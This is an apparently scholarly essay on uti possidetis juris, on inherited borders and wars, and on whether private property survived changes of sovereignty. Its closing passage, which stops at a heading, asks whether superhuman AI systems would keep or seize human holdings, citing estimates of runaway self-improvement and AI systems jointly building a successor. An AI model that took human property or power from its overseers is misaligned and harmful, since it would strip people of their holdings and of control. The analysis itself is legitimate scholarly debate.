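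Recognition from outside matters most in the case of Yugoslavia. The republics were not equally exposed or strong, and Serbia's leaders were prepared to fight. Slovenia and Croatia badly needed the protection that recognition would give them, and the Community had told them which boundaries it would accept. The republics also had governments that could fill in an application within a week, while the Serbs of Croatia had only a rudimentary government. Kosovo's Albanian leaders, who had set up their own institutions, also applied, but the Community did not consider their request.

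## Whether inherited boundaries held and reduced conflict

In May 1998 Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war over Badme, a small border town. Both governments accepted the colonial border set by the treaties Ethiopia had signed with Italy between 1900 and 1908, but they disagreed about which side of it Badme was on. Tens of thousands of soldiers died. In their peace agreement of December 2000, the two governments reaffirmed the principle of the Cairo pledge and left the border to a commission, which put Badme in Eritrea in 2002. Ethiopia kept the town for years afterwards.

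The border survived this war, but the agreement to keep it did not prevent the war. People who praise or blame uti possidetis juris often treat lasting borders and the prevention of war as one result. Whether the rule caused either is a separate question, since a border can also last because neither neighbour is strong enough to move it or because an outside power won't allow it.

### Which lines moved

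| War | The line beforehand | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| War of the Pacific, 1879–84 | Bolivia and Chile had agreed on it by treaty | Chile took Bolivia's whole coast and Peru's province of Tarapacá |
| Chaco War, 1932–35 | Bolivia and Paraguay had never agreed on one | Paraguay got most of the Chaco |
| Ecuador–Peru, 1941 | The colonial limit remained in dispute | Peru got most of the disputed land |
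| Ogaden, 1977–78 | Ethiopia's border with Somalia | Unchanged |
| Ecuador–Peru, 1995 | A treaty line of 1942, unmarked in places | Confirmed in 1998 |
| Croatia, 1991–95 | The republic's boundary | Unchanged |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | The republic's boundary | Unchanged, but the country now has two largely self-governing halves |
| Ethiopia–Eritrea, 1998–2000 | Colonial treaties | Confirmed on paper in 2002 |
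| Ukraine, from 2014 | The Soviet republic's boundary | Russia has annexed Crimea and claims four more regions |

Armies moved several boundaries in Spanish America. In *Border Wars in South America during the 19th Century*, Henderson (2016) writes that wars over disputed boundaries involved every South American nation in that century, and quotes the historian Robert Burr, who called boundary conflicts a "congenital international disease". But these wars did not all arise from unclear boundaries. Bolivia and Chile had replaced their competing colonial claims with a treaty line along the 24th parallel, and nobody doubted that Tarapacá was Peruvian. A rule for locating boundaries could not have stopped Chile from taking Tarapacá, which it wanted for its nitrates and won in war.

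The Chaco War is closer to a failure of the rule itself. Bolivia based its claim on the old district of Charcas, while Paraguay based its claim partly on exploration and settlement. *La guerra del Chaco* therefore discusses the war in terms of both uti possidetis juris and uti possidetis de facto. Spanish officials had left only vague and incomplete descriptions of the limits in the Chaco, so both governments could claim to be defending inherited land. Roughly 100,000 people died in the war.

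Scholars disagree about how well the rule worked. Domínguez, Mares and colleagues write in *Boundary Disputes in Latin America* that it "held successfully over time, with six exceptions", the last in 1941 (quoted in Hensel, Allison and Khanani, *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, 2006). Six exceptions is a substantial number among fewer than twenty countries, particularly since one of the exceptions left Bolivia without access to the sea. Still, no Latin American state has taken a large piece of territory from another by force since 1942.

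African borders have moved much less. Somalia failed to keep the Ogaden. Idi Amin's Uganda annexed a strip of Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzania's army drove his soldiers out and then overthrew him. Libya occupied the Aouzou strip in northern Chad for about two decades but withdrew in 1994 after losing its case at the International Court of Justice. The Halaib triangle on the Red Sea is a partial exception. Egypt took full control of it in the 1990s, and Sudan still claims it. Britain had drawn a political boundary there in 1899 and an administrative one in 1902, and each government prefers the line that gives it the triangle.

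For some years, Croatia's inherited boundary was only a legal claim. Serb forces held more than a quarter of the country from 1991 until Croatia's army retook most of that land in 1995. The last part returned to Croatian control in January 1998, after a period of United Nations administration. Azerbaijan waited even longer to regain Nagorno-Karabakh. In such cases the boundary held in the sense that other governments refused to recognise a change, and the legal owner eventually grew strong enough to recover the land.

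Whether that will happen in Ukraine is uncertain. In September 2022, eight years after taking Crimea, Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian administrative regions, Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, including land its army had never reached. The United Nations General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to declare the annexations invalid. Negotiations, however, have shifted to the land each army holds. An American plan that became public in November 2025 would have treated Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian and frozen the front line in the other two regions. The plan is much closer to Brazil's old rule than to the one Russia and Ukraine accepted in 1991.

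Before Russia took Crimea, conquest seemed to be disappearing. The political scientist Mark Zacher counted 93 wars over territory between 1648 and 1945 and 40 between 1946 and 2000. Land changed hands in about 80 per cent of the earlier wars and about 30 per cent of the later ones. He found no major case of successful conquest after the mid-1970s and credited a norm of territorial integrity. He counted Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as a success for the norm because other states reversed it. Hensel and colleagues repeat his warning that he chose the wars before and after 1945 by different criteria. They also point out that thirteen of the later wars began after 1975, so governments were still attacking their neighbours for land, though they no longer managed to keep it.

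### Do old lines cause fewer disputes?

The most direct evidence comes from Carter and Goemans's *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011). They collected data on the new international borders created in the twentieth century by secession, partition or the use of force. They then compared what happened along borders that followed an earlier administrative frontier, whether inside one state or on its edge, with what happened along borders that did not.

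Borders that followed old lines had fewer territorial disputes later, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to lead to a military confrontation. Because these two effects multiply, a moderate effect at each stage could matter a great deal. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 40 out of 100 newly drawn borders lead to a dispute and half of those disputes lead to a confrontation, giving 20 confrontations. If following an old line halved both rates, 100 borders would produce 20 disputes and 5 confrontations.

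Carter and Goemans also found that states had mostly reused administrative frontiers as new borders, rather than following nationality or choosing lines that were easy to defend. They argue that an old line spares governments a long negotiation and helps the many people who have to act on the same line for years afterwards. The second benefit gets less attention, but it may explain more of the later peace. Where a provincial boundary has existed for decades, farmers, police and tax collectors on both sides already know which office they answer to. They are more likely to test a line that diplomats drew last month.

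This is good evidence for reusing old lines but weaker evidence for uti possidetis juris, because Carter and Goemans classified borders by where they ran, not by whether anyone had invoked the rule. Even without the rule, the Czechs and Slovaks would have had an old administrative line, and it would probably have been peaceful.

### More skirmishes and fewer wars

Hensel, Allison and Khanani tried to test the rule more directly in the region where it originated. They compared territorial claims between former Spanish colonies with all other territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe from 1816 to 2001. For each year of each claim, they recorded whether either side threatened or used force, and whether more than 100 people died in the fighting.

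They accounted for the value of the land, which they scored from 0 to 12 according to features such as resources, strategic position and the people living there. They also accounted for recent fighting over the same claim, the two sides' relative power, and whether both were democracies.

Claims between former Spanish colonies were more likely than other claims to involve some threat or use of force, but less likely to involve more than 100 deaths. The evidence for the second finding is stronger. In every version of the analysis, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2 per cent of the time. For the first finding, the figure was below 3 per cent in one version but only below 14 per cent in the other two.

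The pattern makes some sense, because contradictory royal decrees gave many governments an argument for sending a patrol into a neighbour's forest, but few of them could have supplied an army there. Domínguez and his co-authors say leaders relied on uti possidetis partly because the Andes and the tropical forests made borders expensive to contest. Terrain could therefore explain both the rule's popularity and the small number of large wars.

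The comparison group may also make Latin America look more peaceful than it was, because it includes Western Europe, where claims to places such as Alsace-Lorraine became part of some of the deadliest wars in history.

If the rule reduced fighting, one might expect its effect to grow as more governments accepted it. Hensel and colleagues looked for this by dividing the period at 1848 (the Lima treaty), 1922 (the Swiss award between Colombia and Venezuela) and 1951 (the entry into force of the charter of the Organization of American States). They found no clear difference between the stages. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the years before 1848 supplied only about 1 per cent of their Latin American observations, which left almost nothing from before the rule's acceptance to compare with the later stages.

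They also studied treaties worldwide, distinguishing promises only not to take territory by force from general promises to respect one another's territorial integrity. There were more military disputes over territory each year when the average state had made more promises not to use force. When it had made more general promises, there were fewer disputes, fewer deadly ones and fewer transfers of land.

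Promises not to use force are unlikely to have caused fighting, and Hensel and colleagues suggest that the fighting came first. South American governments signed two of the early treaties in 1933, while Bolivia and Paraguay were at war in the Chaco and Colombia and Peru had been fighting over the town of Leticia. Conversely, governments may be willing to make the broader promise only after they have settled most of their quarrels, in which case the peace attributed to the treaties would already have existed.

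Their classification is also doubtful for Africa. They put the charter of the Organization of African Unity in the second group and say that it ruled out even peaceful challenges to borders. But the ministers' 1986 resolution encouraged members to negotiate over borders.

Hensel and Frederick (2017), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, repeated the earlier analysis with a newer, worldwide list of territorial claims. General promises were again associated with fewer new claims. Existing claims also became less likely to end in conquest. But treaties had no clear effect on whether governments with an existing claim threatened or used force. Hensel and Frederick also report that, in the published version of the earlier research, support for territorial integrity among states in general predicted peace better than whether the two neighbours had signed anything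 themselves. If that is right, the expected reaction of other states restrains a government more than its own promises do.

These studies suggest that the rule mainly helps at the beginning and end of a dispute. Fewer governments make a claim, and those that fight for one rarely keep the land. There is less evidence that the rule calms a dispute already under way, although Carter and Goemans's results suggest that an old boundary might.

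### Why the cause is hard to establish

#### Easy cases may get old lines

Whether governments reuse a boundary depends partly on how well the neighbours already get on. Neighbours on good terms can keep the provincial line. Where two peoples live mixed together and already hate each other, politicians are more likely to demand a new line and armies to draw one. Later fighting along the new line may come from the old hatred rather than from the change of boundary.

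A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose there are 100 new borders, 60 between friendly neighbours and 40 between hostile ones. Friendly neighbours have a 10 per cent chance of a later dispute and hostile ones a 50 per cent chance, wherever their border runs.

| | Friendly neighbours | Hostile neighbours | Expected disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 50 | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 of 60, or 17% |
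| New line | 10 | 30 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 16 of 40, or 40% |

Old lines seem to cut the risk of conflict by more than half, although by assumption they have no effect. A researcher could discover the mistake by comparing friendly pairs of neighbours only with other friendly pairs, and hostile pairs only with other hostile pairs. But it is hard to measure how hostile two neighbours were before they had a border. The problem is serious for Carter and Goemans's data because some of the borders in it were set by force, and a line that marks where two armies stopped separates people who have just been fighting each other.

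Yugoslavia's breakup helps a little in judging whether inherited boundaries reduced conflict, because every republic that left kept its old administrative boundary. The war in Slovenia lasted ten days, Macedonia left without a war, and about 100,000 people died in the war in Bosnia. All three had the same type of boundary, so that cannot explain the difference. Serbia's leaders cared much more about Bosnia, with its large Serb population, than about Slovenia.

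This does not show that inherited boundaries are useless, since Shaw may be right that the alternatives were worse. But nobody can know how 1992 would have gone with different boundaries, and the partitions of India and Palestine, the usual examples of the alternative, were hard cases too.

#### Clear lines may matter more than old ones

Ethiopia and Eritrea had an inherited border, as did Bolivia and Paraguay, but neither pair knew exactly where theirs was. The boundaries of the Yugoslav republics were mostly clear, and once the wars ended there was little doubt about what territory Croatia was entitled to get back.

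A study of territorial claims between 1945 and 2000 by Paul Huth and co-authors, cited by Hensel and Frederick, found that states settled a claim peacefully more easily when international law clearly favoured one side. Uti possidetis juris gives a clear answer only where the old documents are clear. This may help explain why Africa, whose borders came mostly from treaties between states, had fewer border wars than Spanish America, whose borders came from overlapping orders of one king. Touval suggested something similar in 1966 and added that most African colonies had a more orderly path to independence.

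#### Other things changed at the same time

Spanish American governments were citing colonial boundaries by the 1820s but kept fighting over them for more than a century, so the rule alone was not enough to keep the peace. *The Saavedra Lamas Peace* (Schenoni, Goertz and colleagues, 2024) places the turning point in the early 1930s and credits three principles together: territorial integrity, non-intervention and the peaceful settlement of disputes. Governments in the Americas had promoted these principles since shortly after independence, and combined them around the time of the Saavedra Lamas treaty, a 1933 anti-war pact named after Argentina's foreign minister.

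This explanation fits the dates better than uti possidetis juris alone does. War became rarer and shorter, but Schenoni and colleagues go too far when they write that interstate war disappeared from the Americas. Peru and Ecuador fought in 1941 and again in 1995, and El Salvador and Honduras fought a war in 1969 that killed several thousand people.

Great powers may also have helped keep borders quiet. The United States announced its opposition to new European colonies in the Americas in 1823, about when the republics were adopting their rule. Hensel and colleagues did not study whether uti possidetis kept Europeans out, because they saw almost no way to separate its effect from that of American policy. Abramson and Carter found in *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes* that European states made most of their territorial claims when the region's great powers were in crisis,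 as in 1848 and 1870. A long period with few claims may therefore mean that strong states are paying attention. That would also fit the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which began just as the order that had managed both was collapsing.

The effects of the ban on conquest and of the rule are even harder to separate in Africa. Nearly all African states became independent after 1945, when the United Nations Charter prohibited taking land by force, so they never had inherited borders without the ban. Spanish America did have a period of inherited borders before the ban, and its borders moved much more then. This suggests that the ban protected borders more than the rule did, but the two regions differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

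#### Some of the fighting moved indoors

Most of these studies count disputes between states, so their figures would show an improvement if a rule stopped neighbours from fighting over a province, even if it left the people of that province fighting their own government. Hensel and Frederick note that most recent research on territorial integrity has concerned unintended effects of this kind.

Eritreans fought Ethiopia for thirty years before their border became international, so a count of fighting between independent neighbours excludes that war. The war in Bosnia is hard to classify because most of the soldiers were Bosnians, but Serbia and Croatia armed and helped them. Inherited boundaries seem to have limited conquest better than they limited war. The statistics are best at measuring wars between independent states, which also seem to be the wars that these boundaries limited most.

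### Claims that would not settle

Even an old, clear and lawful boundary is of little use while one neighbour refuses to accept it. *Best road to peace begins with borders* (2016), a University of Texas at Dallas summary of research by Paul Diehl and his co-authors, reports that settling a territorial conflict did more to reduce hostility between neighbours than becoming democratic or ending a civil war. This is a reason to care about agreeing where the boundary runs, which uti possidetis leaves unfinished. The comparison may overstate the effect of settlement, however, because rivals who are already tired of their quarrel are more likely to settle it.

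Some Latin American disputes lasted for more than a century. In *Settling Resistant Territorial Disputes*, Schenoni, Goertz and colleagues (2020) studied what ended the most stubborn ones after 1945. They concluded that settlement required a combination of an event that forced the dispute back onto both governments' agendas, a change in what the governments wanted, and help from a third party. In the region and period they studied, these were a military confrontation, democratisation and mediation. The disputes were settled whenever all three were present, and only then.

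Such a perfect result is slightly suspicious, because there were few stubborn disputes and researchers have some freedom in deciding when a government has become democratic. The list also includes military confrontation, which is uncomfortable. On this account, the low-level clashes that Hensel and colleagues found so often in Latin America were sometimes part of how neighbours reached peace.

The long dispute between Ecuador and Peru shows how this could work. A protocol the two countries signed in Rio de Janeiro in January 1942 gave Peru most of the disputed Amazonian land. Ecuador later rejected it, saying an aerial survey had shown that the rivers in the Cordillera del Cóndor did not run as the drafters had assumed. The countries clashed there in 1981, and in 1995 they fought a short war that left more than a thousand people dead or injured. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States,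 which had guaranteed the protocol, then mediated for three years. The war and the mediation clearly meet two of Schenoni and colleagues' conditions. Democratisation is less obvious, since Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, had closed its congress in 1992 and become increasingly authoritarian.

The presidents of Ecuador and Peru signed a settlement at Brasília on 26 October 1998. The frontier followed the 1942 line, so Peru kept sovereignty over Tiwinza, a jungle outpost where many Ecuadorian soldiers had died. But Peru gave Ecuador's government one square kilometre there as private property under Peruvian law, and both governments could tell their voters that they had not given in.

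## What happened to private property when borders were kept

The settlement at Tiwinza worked because a state can rule land that somebody else owns. The same distinction matters when a whole territory gets a new ruler. Under the doctrine of *acquired rights*, the new government takes over the power to make laws and collect taxes, but private rights obtained under the old sovereign's law survive.

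### A Spanish officer and some German farmers

In December 1815 the Spanish governor of East Florida granted 2,000 acres to Juan Percheman, an officer who had helped defend St Augustine. Spain then ceded Florida to the United States in an 1819 treaty, and American land officials rejected Percheman's claim because they had not seen a survey. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the grant in *United States v. Percheman* (1833). Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a king can cede only what belongs to him, which excludes land he has already granted. Marshall also wrote that even a conqueror normally just replaces the sovereign and leaves people's property alone.

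Marshall thought Percheman's title would have been good without any treaty, but a treaty could take rights away. This one annulled Spanish grants made after 24 January 1818. According to Percheman's lawyers, the American negotiators were mainly worried about three enormous grants to Spanish noblemen.

Owners could also lose protection by leaving. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Repentigny* (1866) that inhabitants who left a conquered territory and stayed loyal to its old ruler could no longer count on keeping their property, unless a treaty secured it. This is a large exception, because new governments have most often confiscated the property of people who fled.

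Poland tested the doctrine after the First World War. From 1886 Prussia had settled Germans in its Polish provinces to make the region more German. The settlers paid part of the price of their land at the start and the rest as a fixed rent, and they became full owners only when both sides declared the transfer at the land registry. Poland accepted the titles of 17,240 settlers who had completed this step before the armistice of November 1918. It treated the others as occupants of state land and began to evict them.

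The Permanent Court of International Justice advised in *Settlers of German origin in the territory ceded by Germany to Poland* (1923) that Poland had broken its obligations. "Private rights acquired under existing law do not cease on a change of sovereignty," the court wrote. Prussia's political motive made no difference, because the settlers had given money and work in exchange for their farms.

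But the judges declined to consider when a state may cancel private rights by passing a law. They objected to Poland's law because it treated the settlers worse than other buyers, which a treaty on minorities forbade. The doctrine therefore protects owners when sovereignty changes, but it does not necessarily stop the new state from later taking their land under a law that applies to everyone. The opinion also did little to help the settlers. Motta concludes in *The Permanent Court of Justice and the German Minority in Poland (1923–1934)* that political interests prevailed despite the Court's efforts. Poland eventually paid compensation, but the evicted families generally did not get their farms back.

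Colonising powers seldom applied the doctrine to the people they colonised. Craven's *Colonial Fragments* quotes the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who explained that a European state taking land overseas decided for itself whether the inhabitants' use of the soil counted as property. In 1832, the year before Marshall upheld Percheman's grant, American officials obtained a treaty to remove the Seminoles from Florida.

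### Spanish America: estates for soldiers

On 3 September 1817 Simón Bolívar confiscated the property of Spaniards in Venezuela and of Americans who had taken their side. His law of 10 October divided it among his troops, whom he could rarely pay in cash. A general-in-chief was entitled to 25,000 pesos' worth and a corporal to 700.

Bencomo Barrios, in *Una hacienda para el general Anzoátegui*, prints the file on one of these estates, which had belonged to José Aponte, a Spaniard who had fled. In July 1818 Bolívar ordered officials to hand it over to General José Antonio Anzoátegui. The officials listed everything on it, including a sugar mill, a still, about 250 cacao trees and 38 sugar moulds, and noted that some oxen were missing. Valuers then priced it all, and the general kept the original file as his title deed. The republic was taking its enemies' property while carefully documenting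 the new owners' rights.

Political allegiance mostly decided who lost property. A royalist's wife kept her dowry, her inheritance and half of what the couple had acquired during the marriage, unless she had firmly supported the enemy herself. Heirs who had actively supported the republic before the royalists left Guayana could also keep their inheritances.

The new owners were often people the republic could not safely disappoint. González Segovia and Chirinos (2022), in *Haberes militares*, write that José Antonio Páez had rewarded his *llaneros*, the horsemen of the plains, with property since 1816. Bolívar extended the practice to the whole army. In January 1820 the congress at Angostura decided to pay the soldiers in vouchers instead, but these soon lost 95 per cent of their value. The llaneros demanded land, cattle or houses. Bolívar authorised Páez to distribute property in the plains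 himself, and in May 1821 wrote that he feared peace more than war. Many ordinary soldiers still sold their vouchers for a fraction of their face value, and senior officers were among the main beneficiaries.

Bolívar defended seizing royalist property by saying that men who shed their blood for the country were the rightful creditors of its oppressors. Some of his seizures were responses to those of the Spanish general Pablo Morillo, who had confiscated republicans' estates from 1815. Indigenous communities had less leverage than either army. In 1824 Bolívar ordered officials in Peru to divide communal land into private plots, which made the land much easier for outsiders to buy.

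Mexico expelled many of its Spaniards but did not confiscate their property. The agreements that brought independence in 1821 had promised to respect Europeans' property and let them leave with their fortunes. Congress ordered large numbers of Spaniards to leave in 1827 and again in 1829, though the first law exempted several groups, including many Spaniards with Mexican wives. When Spain recognised Mexico in 1836, both governments stated in the treaty that the republic held no confiscated Spanish property. This left out the losses of those who had to sell in a hurry, because a merchant who has to leave within weeks seldom gets a fair price for his shop. Still, Mexico's Spaniards kept more than Venezuela's royalists did. Mexico became independent through a bargain that included royalist officers, while Bolívar was fighting a war and had an army to pay.

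### Africa: vacant farms, gifts to allies and purchases

Most large companies in Africa kept their rights at independence. Craven finds that the vast majority of *concessions* (government grants to run a mine, railway or plantation) continued under treaties or new constitutions. The lawyer D. P. O'Connell guessed that in 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody had thought of ending a contract.

Continuity took some legal work, however. While Belgium ruled the Congo, a Belgian mining company there was not a foreign investor, and Belgium had no foreign government to protect it from. Craven describes how colonial powers arranged for such companies to count as foreign after independence and so be entitled to diplomatic protection. On 17 June 1960, less than two weeks before the Congo became independent, Belgium passed a law moving the headquarters of the Compagnie du Katanga to Brussels.

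Individual owners and smaller businesses had more varied fortunes.

| Country | Who lost | Who kept their holdings or got paid |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1962–63 | Settlers who had fled, then the remaining French farmers | French oil companies, until 1971 |
| Uganda, 1972 | Asians, including many Ugandan citizens | British tea companies, for a few more months |
| Zaire, 1973 | Foreign shopkeepers, traders and planters | Most large investors with government agreements |
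| Kenya, from 1962 | Africans who could not afford to buy back land | European farmers, who could sell or stay |

Algeria's representatives made the most explicit promise to protect private property. In the Evian agreements of March 1962, they accepted that nobody would lose property rights "without fair compensation previously agreed upon". France offered aid, including help with the cost of land reform. The negotiators expected most of the country's approximately one million Europeans to stay, but the great majority fled within months, amid attacks by settler extremists and reprisals against Europeans. Farm workers occupied many of the abandoned estates. On 18 March 1963, exactly a year after the agreements, the government issued a decree that let it take over "vacant" property. It nationalised the remaining French farms that October.

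The same agreements covered the oil companies, which kept their concessions until Algeria took majority control in 1971. Algeria needed the companies' engineers, equipment and customers, whereas Algerian workers already knew how to run the farms. The French government also watched the companies closely because France wanted the oil. A treaty promise seems to have helped owners whom Algeria had another reason to leave alone.

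In August 1972, ten years after Uganda's independence, President Idi Amin gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave. Many held British passports. Britain cut off aid and admitted about 28,000 people, but it could not save their property. Amin's government handed out more than 5,000 businesses and farms, many of them to soldiers. The Asians had been very useful to Uganda's economy, but Amin needed to reward the army more than he needed their business skills. In the 1990s a later government, which wanted foreign investment and loans, returned several thousand properties.

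President Mobutu of Zaire made a similar choice in November 1973, when he gave foreign-owned shops and plantations to politicians and other allies. Many of the new owners sold off the stock and did not replace it. By 1976 Mobutu was offering former owners a majority share if they came back.

Kenya instead bought over a million acres from European farmers and resold the land in smaller plots, under a programme that Britain and the World Bank had agreed to finance before independence in December 1963. The independence constitution also required full compensation for any property the government took. European farmers therefore had a buyer backed by British money, which protected them more than Britain's protests protected Uganda's Asians. The African buyers had to repay loans for land that, in many cases, the colonial government had taken from Africans without paying.

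### Seizures that answered earlier seizures

Kenya's programme shows why many people defended taking land without full payment. If the first owner lost a farm by force, a rule that protects the present owner makes the seizure permanent. Algeria had a strong case of this kind because France confiscated more than 400,000 hectares from Algerian communities after an uprising in 1871, and much of it went to settlers.

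Concessions raised the same problem. In 1888 agents of the British businessman Cecil Rhodes obtained all the mineral rights in the lands of Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe. Craven cites a historian who doubts that Lobengula had the power to give land away or controlled all the areas the agreement covered. Rhodes's British South Africa Company claimed the minerals of what is now Zambia under similar agreements with other rulers and collected royalties for decades. Hours before Zambia's independence in October 1964, the company gave up the claim for £4 million, half of it paid by Britain.

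O'Connell argued that a new state that ended a concession should pay for the capital and labour the company had put in, because otherwise the state would unjustly enrich itself. Craven objects that this ignores the minerals and profits the company had taken out, which would also have to be counted to determine who had enriched whom.

Mohammed Bedjaoui, an Algerian lawyer who had advised his country's negotiators at Evian, attacked the whole doctrine in a 1969 report to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts legal rules. *The Concept of Acquired Rights in International Law* describes the "marked turbulence" his report caused. Bedjaoui kept the doctrine out of the Commission's draft treaty, but Craven thinks this came too late to matter much, since most colonies were already independent and had accepted the old concessions.

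Governments had reached a partial compromise in the UN General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962). It lets a state nationalise property for reasons of public need, security or national interest, but requires the state to pay the owner "appropriate compensation" under its own rules and international law. Western governments had usually demanded full and prompt payment, and "appropriate" could be read to allow less. The resolution passed by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions.

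In the preamble, the UN General Assembly stated that the compensation rule did not affect any government's position on property that people had acquired under colonial rule. Algeria, which was already deciding what to do with the settlers' estates, could therefore vote for the resolution without promising to pay for them.

The argument from earlier wrongs is strongest when land goes back to the people who lost it or to their descendants, which often did not happen. Algeria turned most of the settlers' farms over to workers' committees under state supervision, and Anzoátegui had no earlier claim to Aponte's sugar mill. The argument hardly applies to Uganda's Asians, most of whom had built up shops and workshops rather than taken anyone's land. As in boundary disputes, the argument also requires deciding how far back to go. A government that starts in 1871 will find different rightful owners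 from one that starts in 1830, when France invaded Algeria.

### Yugoslavia: houses, flats and savings

In Annex G of their 2001 agreement on succession, the successor states of Yugoslavia promised to recognise and restore the property rights that people and firms had held on 31 December 1990, whatever their citizenship. Transfers that owners had made under duress after that date were void. The governments deliberately chose a date before the war, and it determines which property rights are recognised, just as the critical date determines which boundary is.

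By then the war had displaced about half of Bosnia's population. Authorities on all sides had passed laws on "abandoned" homes and moved other people into them. These laws resembled Algeria's decree on vacant property, but in Bosnia soldiers had often driven the owners out to empty their homes.

The Dayton peace agreement of December 1995 gave Bosnia's refugees the right to recover their homes, but local officials obstructed this for years. In 1999 the High Representative, the foreign official who supervised the agreement, imposed new property laws and began dismissing officials who would not apply them. By the end of 2004, the authorities had dealt with more than 90 per cent of some 200,000 claims. Many owners then sold their homes instead of going back, so the prewar ethnic mix did not return.

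Croatia's government faced much weaker outside supervision than Bosnia's. It returned most private houses to Serbs who had fled. But many city families had lived in "socially owned" flats, which they did not own but could occupy for life and pass on to relatives. Croatian courts cancelled these rights for more than 20,000 households, mostly Serb, usually because the tenants had been away for over six months. Bosnia had to restore the same kind of right. The main difference seems to be that Bosnia had a foreign official who could overrule local ones.

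Annex G has been less effective for companies that owned hotels or shops in another republic. Croatian courts decided that companies could not rely on the annex until the states had made further agreements, because its terms were too general. That ruling gave a government holding such property little reason to negotiate.

Savers had a similar problem. Yugoslavs had deposited large sums of German marks and other foreign currencies in local banks, and by 1991 the banks could not repay them. Afterwards each new state took responsibility mainly for deposits at branches on its own territory. In 1994 Slovenia moved most of the business of Ljubljanska Banka to a new bank and left the old one with its debts to savers in Sarajevo and elsewhere. Serbia likewise did not repay savers at a Serbian bank's branch in Tuzla, Bosnia. The savers got nothing while the successor states negotiated for years over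 who should pay.

Three of the savers took all five successor states to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Ališić and Others* (2014), the judges held that Slovenia and Serbia had violated the savers' right to property. The two states owned or controlled the banks, and the judges found that failed negotiations did not justify making savers wait more than twenty years. The court gave both countries a year to arrange repayment for everyone in the same position, and both later passed laws to do so. The savers had no army and few votes in either country, but both states had agreed to obey the court's judgments.

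### Did leaders who kept borders also keep property?

The evidence does not show that leaders who kept inherited borders were committed to keeping inherited property. In 1963, Algeria defended its colonial frontier against Morocco and took over the settlers' farms. Amin and Mobutu redistributed thousands of businesses in countries whose borders their neighbours had promised to respect.

One reason for the difference is that a border agreement binds governments that can harm each other. Kenya's leaders had to consider what Somalia might claim if they questioned the colonial lines. Amin had no similar reason to fear the Asian shopkeepers whose property he seized in Uganda. Secure borders may have made confiscation easier, because governments that promised not to interfere with each other's territory usually did not intervene when property there was confiscated.

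O'Connell's guess and Craven's findings both suggest that most large contracts survived the change of government itself. The danger of confiscation often came later, when a ruler needed to pay soldiers, reward allies or satisfy people without land. Nobody has compiled a list of all holdings before and after independence, so the rate of confiscation is unknown. Historians write about seizures far more often than about farms that stayed in the same family, so their accounts don't show that independence usually led to confiscation.

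Owners fared best when somebody paid for their holdings or could force the government to return them, as in Kenya and Bosnia. Being useful to the government also helped, but only while it cared about losing the owners and could not replace them. Unenforced treaties gave owners little immediate protection, though they sometimes supported later claims. Fleeing was especially dangerous because owners could no longer resist and the government could call their property abandoned.

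## Whether AI systems would keep the human allocation of holdings

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how people who had just agreed to respect property would decide who owned what. He thought they would choose a simple rule and let each person "continue to enjoy what he is at present master of". They could instead give each thing to whoever would use it best, but several people might use it equally well, and everyone judges that question in his own favour. People can accept Hume's rule without thinking the result fair, as long as they all find it easier to agree on than the alternatives.

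Some writers expect AI systems to reason similarly if they become far more capable than people. On this view, human owners would not need the outside protectors or buyers that helped some owners after independence, because AI systems would want settled property for their own purposes and humans would already be on record as the owners.

Hume's rule protects humans less well than it seems to, because it follows possession. It is closer to Brazil's version of uti possidetis than to the Spanish American one. If AI systems already run the power stations when the rule takes effect, it favours the AI systems, even if humans are the registered shareholders. A rule that protected humans who no longer ran anything would have to follow legal title, and the other parties would have less reason to see title as the obvious basis for a rule.

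### The argument in three premises

1. Many AI systems with different aims will exist, and they will need settled lines among themselves.
2. Human law already supplies a complete allocation of holdings.
3. Reopening part of that allocation endangers the rest.

The conclusion that AI systems will leave human holdings alone follows only if the danger a seizure poses to those systems outweighs what they would gain from it, so most of the dispute is about the third premise.

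A single AI system that outgrew all the others would have no one to agree boundaries with. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi argues that this is unlikely. He uses a model in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, an AI that improves its own software speeds up without limit, and if it is below 1, the improvement fizzles out. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But the supply of chips would barely grow during such a burst of improvement, so he puts the chance of a runaway at 5–10 per cent.

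Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, call the same question hard in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that several AI systems might build one successor to represent all their goals, which would also end the need for boundaries. Assadi doubts this would be easy, since any of the builders could hide a back door in the successor.

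Human law also doesn't assign an owner to everything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, so if an AI system expected to expand into space, most of what it wanted would have no owner.

A more awkward problem is that the existing allocation makes AI systems themselves the property of companies. Assadi would change this. In the interview *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he said that if AI systems had rights, humans could still own basically anything except AI, much as people kept their other property when slavery ended. The comparison supports his proposal but weakens his third premise, because slaveholders in the American South lost an enormous amount of wealth in 1865 without compensation, and property in general survived. The change took a civil war, but the new limit on what people could own lasted.

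### Why AI systems might respect human owners

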